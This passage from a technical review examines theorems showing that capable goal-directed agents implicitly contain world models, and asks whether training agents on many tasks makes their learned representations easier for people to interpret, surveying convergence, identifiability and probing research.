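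Deeper questions soon brought little improvement. For agents trained for 500 steps, going from depth 50 to depth 600 reduced the error only from 0.157 to 0.155. The remaining error probably comes from the agents themselves, since questioning an agent cannot produce more accurate estimates than the agent has.

These agents learned explicit world models from their data and planned with them. The procedure had no access to those models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. The experiment doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

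### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied agents that are perfect at myopic goals, where the agent must reach one of a set of states in its next step. They proved that, whatever such an agent's policy is, any single transition probability could still have any value from 0 to 1.

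The proof uses an example world where all actions have the same effects, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. A myopic agent's choices can still reveal that one action is at least as likely as another to reach a given state, but not how likely either is.

The same gap affects the best-known earlier claim, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) states it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows something much weaker. Under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, and Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model. But that policy may take the same action in every state. A robot that has to keep the lamp as it is can stay put forever, and its policy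 would count as a model of the ring. The 2025 theorem sets a stricter standard for a model, because the recovered probabilities are enough to simulate the environment.

### When competence is uneven

Real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others, but the theorem requires one failure rate for every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this premise by proving that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that reacts only to the current state will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal.

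This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which needs competence only up to a fixed depth. It does weaken the idea that an observer can make the estimate as accurate as they like by asking deeper questions, since an imperfect agent of this kind will eventually fail them. However, the result covers a narrow class of agents. Many sequential goals, such as visiting the kitchen and then returning the same way, require an agent to remember what it has already done, and the agents in the 2025 theorem may use their whole history.

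Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. Their bets compare neighbouring exact counts. The robot with slipping wheels should prefer exactly 7 successes in ten to exactly 6, and exactly 7 to exactly 8, which places its success probability between 0.636 and 0.727. For goals that isolate one transition, with a failure rate below a half, they prove an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

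With $\delta=0.01$, $p=0.5$ and $n=100$, the new bound is 0.0076, while the original is 0.071. But the new bound's second term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because neighbouring counts near the average are almost equally likely and a slightly suboptimal agent may choose either. With $\delta=0.1$ and $n=10{,}001$, the new bound is about 0.031, which is looser than the original bound of 0.0075.

Certification also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. It can therefore confirm that an agent has learned something the observer already knows, but it can't uncover new facts about the world. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent took nearly the shortest route to fetch the key and open the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often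 got stuck in loops.

They also prove that an incompetent agent can mislead an observer. For a set of goals on which an agent does badly, they construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. A robot that always bets on "more than $k$" would look almost perfect to someone who believed its wheels never slip. The observer must therefore check the agent's performance in the real world before trusting what its behaviour implies.

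Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on the average shortfall $\bar\delta$. For one choice of the constants in the theorem, the average error after $m$ tries is at most about

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt m}+1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term of order $1/m$. An average shortfall of 4% therefore allows an average error of 0.06 however many tries the goals contain. This is the cost of using an average, since an agent may fail completely on the few transitions it knows nothing about. The theorem goes some way towards explaining the earlier experiment, where the agents had a low average shortfall but failed some goals entirely.

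### Random choices

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that only rather poor agents can avoid learning the probabilities by choosing at random. An agent that flips a fair coin for every bet has at least half the best success probability, because the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1. The probabilities can't be recovered from its choices, so the proof requires $\delta<1/2$.

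Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the two chances differ enough. The observer looks for the largest $k$ at which the agent is at least as likely to bet on "more than $k$" as on "at most $k$", and divides it by the number of tries. With $L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac1m.$$

For $\delta=0.1$, $p=0.5$ and 50 tries, this gives 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. As $\delta$ approaches a half, $L$ grows without limit. Cifuentes compares this with randomised algorithms, which can often solve a problem with less insight into it than a deterministic method needs.

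### Fewer and simpler goals

The original bets are much more complicated than they sound. "At most 25 of 50" covers every sequence of 50 successes and failures that meets the condition, and the two alternatives together cover all $2^{50}$ sequences, about a million billion.

Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. The robot on the ring fails a single try with probability 0.3, succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.343, and succeeds four times in a row with probability 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices alone place the robot's probability of success on a single try between about 0.682 and 0.725.

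For deterministic agents, the error falls as $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the general bound. The result also covers imperfect agents with $\delta<1/2$. It considerably strengthens the original theorem because the agent no longer has to master a huge range of goals. The number of bets needed for each transition grows only in proportion to $n$.

### Hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't observe the full state. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds, even if the agent observes nothing.

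The goals make this easy because an agent that moves at random will eventually reach every state and take every action there, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent can therefore complete its tries without knowing where it is, and only needs to know which bet to place first.

Random movement can even be necessary for a robot without memory. Suppose two rooms look the same, but the robot needs a different action to leave each one. It never gets through both if it always does the same thing in rooms that look alike, but it eventually will if it chooses actions at random.

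Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the dynamics, so nobody could recover them from it. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. The extension is mathematically sound, but it supports few conclusions about robots with poor cameras and time limits.

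When states are hidden, Nayebi instead has the agent bet on future observations by predicting whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given result. Low average regret on these bets requires memory, because the agent has to distinguish two histories if they clearly call for different bets, but it doesn't reveal the hidden dynamics. In the float-and-reset system of Littman and colleagues, for example, an agent that bets well on the result of a reset must remember how recently it last reset. The predictions that make up a predictive state representation are thus necessary as well as sufficient, at least to the extent that the tasks test them.

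### What a changed environment requires

In all these results, the environment stays the same and only the goal changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to the environment itself must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what influences what.

The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition. To control an outcome when other things are disturbed, the agent must know how the outcome depends on its direct causes. When something disturbs those causes, the agent must also know what affects them, and so on back through everything that influences the outcome.

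This is more than the dynamics contain. Suppose the ring has a lamp and a light sensor that always change in the same step. The lamp may be driving the sensor, or the sensor may be switching the lamp. The transition probabilities can be identical in both cases, so an agent pursuing goals in this fixed world doesn't need to know which is true. The difference matters if somebody covers the sensor with tape, because this affects the lamp only if the sensor controls it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

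Nayebi adds that the dynamics give the probability of each result after each action, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. A robot whose wheels slipped when it moved clockwise can't tell from these probabilities whether they would also have slipped at that moment if it had moved counterclockwise.

### Is this really a world model?

The goals in the proof, such as having a delivery robot slip at most six times in ten, may seem too artificial for the result to apply to useful agents. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small subset of goals, that many other subsets would probably also work, and that several existing agents already accept goals in the same formal language. Cifuentes uses simpler goals, which strengthens this reply.

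But the choice of goals matters more than the reply suggests, because the bets need a goal that still depends on the agent's first action long after the agent has taken it. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't depend on that first action unless the state includes a record of the bet. Suppose the robot's wheels are broken and a conveyor belt carries it round the ring at random, whatever it does. The agent could then be optimal for every ordinary reward by always taking the action that gives the most immediate reward, and its behaviour would reveal nothing about the belt. Its choices between bets on where the belt will carry it would reveal the belt's probabilities.

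This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about agents that serve arbitrary rewards, such as those with forward-backward representations. If such an agent also predicts every value exactly, its predictions determine the dynamics, but its choices alone may not determine them.

The bets also test arithmetic, because an agent may know the probability of slipping and still misjudge the chance of at most six slips in ten attempts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

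Another objection is that a policy can determine a model without the agent storing or using one. For example, an agent could act from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An observer could recover the dynamics by querying the table about bets, although no entry is a transition probability or a prediction of the next state. Richens and colleagues accept this. They claim that the policy contains the information in a world model, and explicitly do not claim that the agent plans with it. Their claim is still useful for studying neural networks, because a network's internal activity produces its policy, so the information must be somewhere in the network, though the theorem doesn't establish where or in what form.

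Whether to call this information a world model is partly a matter of definition. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term has been used for learned simulators, video generators and predictors of dynamics, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Under the stricter definition in this literature, a world model predicts the next state. The agent that answers the bets may have no part that does this, and the observer builds the predictor from the agent's answers.

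Building the world model would also take many bets. An observer who halves the range of possible values of $k$ with each bet needs about six bets to find where the agent's choice switches over 50 tries. The small worlds in the experiment have 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so this would take about 12,000 bets. For a robot with a camera, nobody could even list the states.

The observer decides what counts as a state, such as cell 1, describes the goal in terms of these states and obtains a probability for each transition between them. An agent might group situations in a completely different way internally and still give the same answers, as long as it can work out what the goals mean. The recovered model therefore describes the world in terms of the observer's states, whatever concepts the agent uses.

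## Whether serving many tasks makes abstractions easier to understand

If a robot must serve many tasks and some of them depend on a lamp's setting, its network has to contain that setting in some form. But the setting may be spread over fifty numbers that all depend on the robot's position too. Even if training produced the same fifty numbers every time, people might not understand them. Whether the information is present, whether training determines its coordinates (the individual numbers), and whether a person can understand it are therefore separate questions. Most of the evidence concerns the first.

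### Fewer representations for more tasks

The main argument that generality makes representations less alien comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They reason that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so the range of possible representations narrows as a system solves more tasks. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis and expect the narrowing to push different systems towards a shared model of reality.

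There are 203 ways to divide the six states of the ring with the lamp into classes. For the reward "be in cell 3", 8 of these separate all states with different optimal Q-values, because the two states of each cell can be together or separate. For "lamp on", 25 do. Only one division works for both tasks, and it puts each state in its own class.

The reward that depended on both cell and lamp shows how serving many tasks might make an abstraction easier for a person to understand. That reward gave five classes, because the lamp mattered in cells 2 and 3 but not in cell 1. An agent that serves every reward needs six classes, but a person can describe them all by the cell and whether the lamp is on, with no exception to remember. This goes beyond what Huh and colleagues argue, and an example with six states doesn't show that large networks behave the same way.

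Their own evidence comes mostly from vision and language. They compared 78 vision models in pairs, listing each image's nearest neighbours in both models and measuring how much the lists overlapped. Models that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models on matching captions and pictures. Some of the shared structure was familiar to people, since distances between colours learned from text or from images roughly matched human colour perception.

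Huh and colleagues had not yet seen the same convergence in robotics. They also expect that specialised systems may keep using shortcuts that don't reflect reality. And models may become more human-like because researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, rather than because the models serve many tasks.

### Seven tasks about one map

Core Francisco Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the multitask argument under controlled conditions. He trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to answer questions about 5,075 real cities. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities and deciding whether two line segments cross. The training data contained only answers and arbitrary city labels, not coordinates.

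Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional surface, and the compass task separate clusters. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Park measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items and equals 1 for a perfect match. Average CKA reached about 0.85 in three of the four layers he examined. A standard projection of the representation in a network trained on all seven tasks showed a recognisable map of the world.

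However, Park could already recover the cities' coordinates from most of the single-task networks with a linear probe, which predicts a variable as a weighted sum of a network's activations. The extra tasks therefore did more to make the map easy to see than to add information about position. Why they made the map easier to see is still unknown. All seven tasks were also geometric, so a map was the obvious structure for them to share.

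Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. A person who knows where a new city is can use that for any of the seven tasks. When Park taught the seven-task network about the new cities through distance questions, it could use them only for distance, but teaching it through angle questions helped with every task. So the network may not have had a single map for all seven tasks, although Park also considers that the map may have been good and further training failed to update it correctly.

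*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that representations converge if an agent's tasks together cover the space of underlying variables. This is a reason to consider which tasks an agent learns as well as how many.

### When two representations count as the same

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise by chance when representations have many dimensions and the test has few samples. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to raise the scores of deeper networks because they have more pairs.

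To correct for both effects, they compared the real scores with scores from shuffled samples, in which the items no longer matched. After the correction, measures of overall structure such as CKA mostly stopped rising with model size, while agreement about nearest neighbours kept rising. The networks agreed on which items were close together but not on how close they were. Neighbour lists are less sensitive to network width. With $n$ samples and $k$ neighbours, two unrelated representations share an average of $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 images.

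Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so it is still unclear whether overall structure converges.

The similarity that remains may also come from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that networks with random weights are more alike than trained ones. The trained models are similar mainly in how they process their input, not in how they reason.

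The answer also depends on which differences between representations researchers ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues can't be assessed until researchers specify these differences. Suppose two representations count as the same whenever a linear map turns one into the other. Such a map almost always exists if each representation has at least as many dimensions as there are test samples, so finding one means little. If distances must instead match exactly, networks of different sizes will generally fail the test.

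According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), convergence in models that predict the results of actions is largely unexplored.

### Skills that reveal the state

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about what an agent's representation contains when it learns skills with contrastive successor features. The agent follows skills $z$ and receives the reward $(\phi(o')-\phi(o))^\top z$, as in METRA, where $o$ and $o'$ are consecutive observations. Its encoder $\phi$ learns to make the skill identifiable from the change in features. In one example, a robot explores a maze with only a camera, and the question is whether its features capture its position and orientation.

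Suppose the true state is a vector $s$ of $d$ numbers and no two states produce the same observation. The theorem assumes that every step changes the state by the same distance and that all directions of change are equally common overall. Under skill $z$, changes cluster around one direction:

$$p(s'-s\mid z)\ \propto\ e^{\kappa\, z^\top(s'-s)},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how tightly they cluster. The skills must point in enough different directions, an ideal observer must be able to identify the skill from a single step, and training must reach the best possible solution. Under these assumptions,

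$$\phi(o')-\phi(o)=A\,(s'-s)$$

for some fixed matrix $A$.

This follows from comparing two skills. Given a step, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is a linear function of the change in state. A perfect encoder must reproduce this log ratio, and it can do so only through the inner product of the change in features and the difference between the two skill vectors. If the differences between skill vectors cover every direction, the change in features must also be a linear function of the change in state. The encoder can therefore stretch, rotate or mix the true variables, but it can't transform them nonlinearly.

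The assumptions are demanding. For example, a lamp that is either on or off can't change by the same distance in every direction. Reizinger and colleagues use earlier measurements of learned features to support the two assumptions about directions, but the theorem requires those assumptions to hold for the true state.

The experiments tested the result on a simulated half-cheetah, an ant and a four-legged robot, using an encoder with as many outputs as there were numbers in the true state. A linear map from the features to the true state fitted well when the agent observed the state directly. In that case the encoder could copy its input, although nothing guaranteed that it would keep all of it. When the four-legged robot learned from images, its features still had a strong linear relation to the state, but the relation for changes in features was weaker.

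Training on a small fixed set of skills gave worse results, as expected from the theorem. When the encoder had fewer outputs than the true state had dimensions, the state was harder to recover linearly, but the best of the agent's skills still performed well on later tasks. So an agent can be useful even if its features are hard to interpret.

The theorem doesn't determine individual coordinates, because $A$ is unknown. One training run may use a skill code for moving north that another uses for moving east. In a simulator, researchers can find $A$ by comparing features with the true state. For a real robot, someone has to label examples. If the theorem held exactly for an ant with 29 state variables, 30 suitably varied states with exact labels would be enough to determine the map, including any constant offset. This estimate follows from the algebra, but Reizinger and colleagues don't give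 it. The estimate suggests that linear recovery could make a representation much easier to interpret, but only for variables that people think to label.

### Mixing the coordinates

The numbers in a forward-backward (FB) representation are also not uniquely determined, because training fixes only the product $F^\top B$. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can define

$$F'(s,a,z')=A\,F(s,a,A^\top z'),\qquad B'(s)=A^{-\top}B(s),$$

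where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$. A reward that previously had task vector $z$ now has $z'=A^{-\top}z$. The matrices cancel in both products that matter:

$$F'(s,a,z')^\top B'(s^+)=F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+),\qquad F'(s,a,z')^\top z'=F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

The new representation therefore predicts the same visits and values and chooses the same actions. These predictions give no reason to prefer either version, so a single coordinate of $F$, $B$ or $z$ need not have a meaning of its own.

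The penalty that Touati and colleagues use to keep $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ close to the identity matrix removes some of this freedom. If $B$ satisfies the condition exactly, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B'B'^\top]=(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

This equals the identity only if $A$ is a rotation or a reflection. Zheng and colleagues give rotation as an example of why FB has more than one solution, and the algebra above extends this to any invertible matrix. Sampling task vectors at random from a sphere doesn't determine a unique solution either, since rotating the sphere leaves it unchanged.

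A rotation can make simple coordinates hard to interpret. For example, a robot can be on the left or right of a room, and a lamp can be off or on, with all four states equally common. One representation has a number for position and a number for the lamp. Rotating it by 45 degrees and reversing one sign gives the sum and difference of those two numbers, each divided by $\sqrt2$.

| State | Position | Lamp | First mixed number | Second mixed number |
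|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, lamp off | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Left, lamp on | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Right, lamp off | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Right, lamp on | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The first mixed number is positive if the robot is on the right with the lamp on, negative if it is on the left with the lamp off, and 0 otherwise. Few people would form this concept, yet a linear probe can still recover the robot's position and the lamp's state perfectly from the mixed numbers. The distances between the four states are unchanged, so CKA and nearest-neighbour lists can't distinguish the two versions. Even perfect agreement on these measures therefore wouldn't show that training determines the coordinates.

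Some methods determine their features more fully. Laplacian features are ordered by eigenvalue, and each is unique up to scale and sign unless it shares its eigenvalue with another. But a uniquely determined feature can still be an unnatural way to describe the world. In a corridor of a hundred cells, the fiftieth Laplacian feature is a wave with about 25 peaks. A person would describe a robot's position in the corridor as "cell 37" rather than as the heights of many waves.

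### Place cells, grid cells and human predictions

Similar waves appear in a theory about the brain. Place cells are neurons that become active when an animal is at a particular location, while grid cells become active at many locations arranged in a regular pattern. In 2017, Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that place cells encode the successor representation and grid cells correspond to its eigenvectors (as described in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026).

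Côté-Gauthier and colleagues use this idea to design an agent. They choose features that one step of a random walk only rescales, on average, by a factor $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, such a feature has been rescaled by $\lambda^k$, so its discounted sum is

$$\psi=\phi+\gamma\lambda\phi+\gamma^2\lambda^2\phi+\dots=\frac{\phi}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

In the corridor of three cells, the slope (1, 0, −1) has $\lambda=0.5$ and the pattern (1, −2, 1) has $\lambda=-0.5$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long-term sum multiplies the slope by about 1.82 and the other pattern by about 0.69. The agent doesn't need to learn these successor features with a network. When the goal moves, it only has to fit new reward weights.

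The researchers tested this in a small maze where the goal alternated between two places. Their agents kept close to the maximum return, while the two comparison agents lost most of their return each time the goal changed. However, the comparison agents had to learn from images, while the new agents were given either precomputed features or the number of the maze cell they were in. The new agents' values reflected the walls, so neighbouring cells on opposite sides of a barrier could have very different values. A person judging the length of a route would also consider the walls. The study uses the theory about grid cells as a design principle and doesn't test it on brains.

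In two behavioural experiments published in 2017, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted more easily when rewards changed than when the sequence of events leading to them changed. Stored successor predictions would produce this pattern, because they stay valid when only the rewards change but become wrong when the sequence does.

These findings suggest that people and reward-free agents may make some predictions in a similar way, but they don't show that a person could understand the agent's features. People find their way around without being able to describe what their own neurons encode, so even a representation copied from the brain might be hard to interpret.

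### What people notice and how much they can follow

An agent with limited capacity has to leave out some information, which may be important to people. FB training keeps the features that best describe how rewards relate to values across its data. If a kitchen stove is sometimes on but this hardly affects how the robot moves, an encoder with fifty numbers may use them for the robot's joints and position, though a person entering the kitchen might notice the stove first. No experiment has established how common such mismatches are, but they are a plausible result of choosing features by dynamics and data.

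When an agent has more capacity, serving more tasks can make each distinction more familiar but the whole representation harder to follow. A robot trained only for "lamp on" can describe its situation with one yes-or-no fact, while a robot that must keep 20 independent facts of this kind has about a million possible states. A person can learn these facts one at a time if each has its own coordinate, but not if every coordinate mixes all 20. This too is an inference from the examples, not an experimental result.

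A single task doesn't always produce strange representations. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents to find the same goal in a branching maze, and both succeeded. The agents' networks differed only in their output layers. One agent used DQN, which learns the values of actions, and the other used PPO, which mainly learns a policy directly.

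DQN gave similar representations to places in matching positions on different branches, while PPO gave similar representations to places where the best action was the same. These groupings overlapped little, since only 5% of the pairs of places with the same best action were also in matching positions. To check whether the difference came from how the agents collected data, Halvagal and colleagues trained another value-learning agent that collected data as PPO does, and its representations resembled DQN's. A person can describe both groupings in a few words, so the learning objective can change a representation without making it hard to understand. The experiment didn't include a reward-free agent.

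### Probing reward-free agents

Comparisons between reward-free and single-reward agents are rare. The closest is a small experiment in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019). Linear probes recovered information about the game's state less well from PPO agents trained on 50 million frames than from the baselines, which included encoders trained without rewards. The paper calls this result preliminary. Linear probes can also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, so the PPO agents may have kept more than the probes detected.

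*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains Atari encoders without rewards and then tests how well a probe can predict rewards from their outputs. Encoders that did better also tended to support better game play later. This makes the probe useful for choosing an encoder, but it doesn't test whether people can understand one.

An agent's performance is also a poor guide to what a probe will find. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes language models trained with rewards on tasks with a hidden state. In one run, two versions of the model saved 15 training iterations apart were both at peak reward, but a probe scored 1.00 on one and 0.46 on the other (chance was at most 0.20). In other cases, the state remained readable after the reward collapsed. Training on one reward therefore doesn't necessarily erase information the task no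 longer uses, especially if the model had it before training.

Even a successful probe does not establish what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone can't settle this. A feature whose value is high whenever the lamp is on might represent the lamp, the brightness of the room, or "lamp or sunlight". Researchers would have to test situations where these possibilities differ, for example by opening the curtains with the lamp off.

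No controlled study seems to have tested whether people understand reward-free agents better than single-reward ones. Such a study could use a simulated home and give every agent the same recorded experience, network size and number of features. One agent would learn from a single reward, others from ten or a hundred, and one from no reward. An untrained network would serve as a baseline.

Researchers would use probes to test whether each agent had kept variables such as the positions of doors and the state of the stove, including variables that its training rewards didn't depend on. They would also repeat the training from different random starting weights to see whether the same coordinates reappeared without anyone rotating them to match. Volunteers would then study situations that an agent treats as similar and predict how it would classify new ones or act in them. Researchers would repeat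 all this in homes with more objects and more varied wallpaper. If generality makes abstractions easier to understand, the volunteers' predictions should improve as the number of training tasks grows, and the advantage should persist in the more complicated homes.
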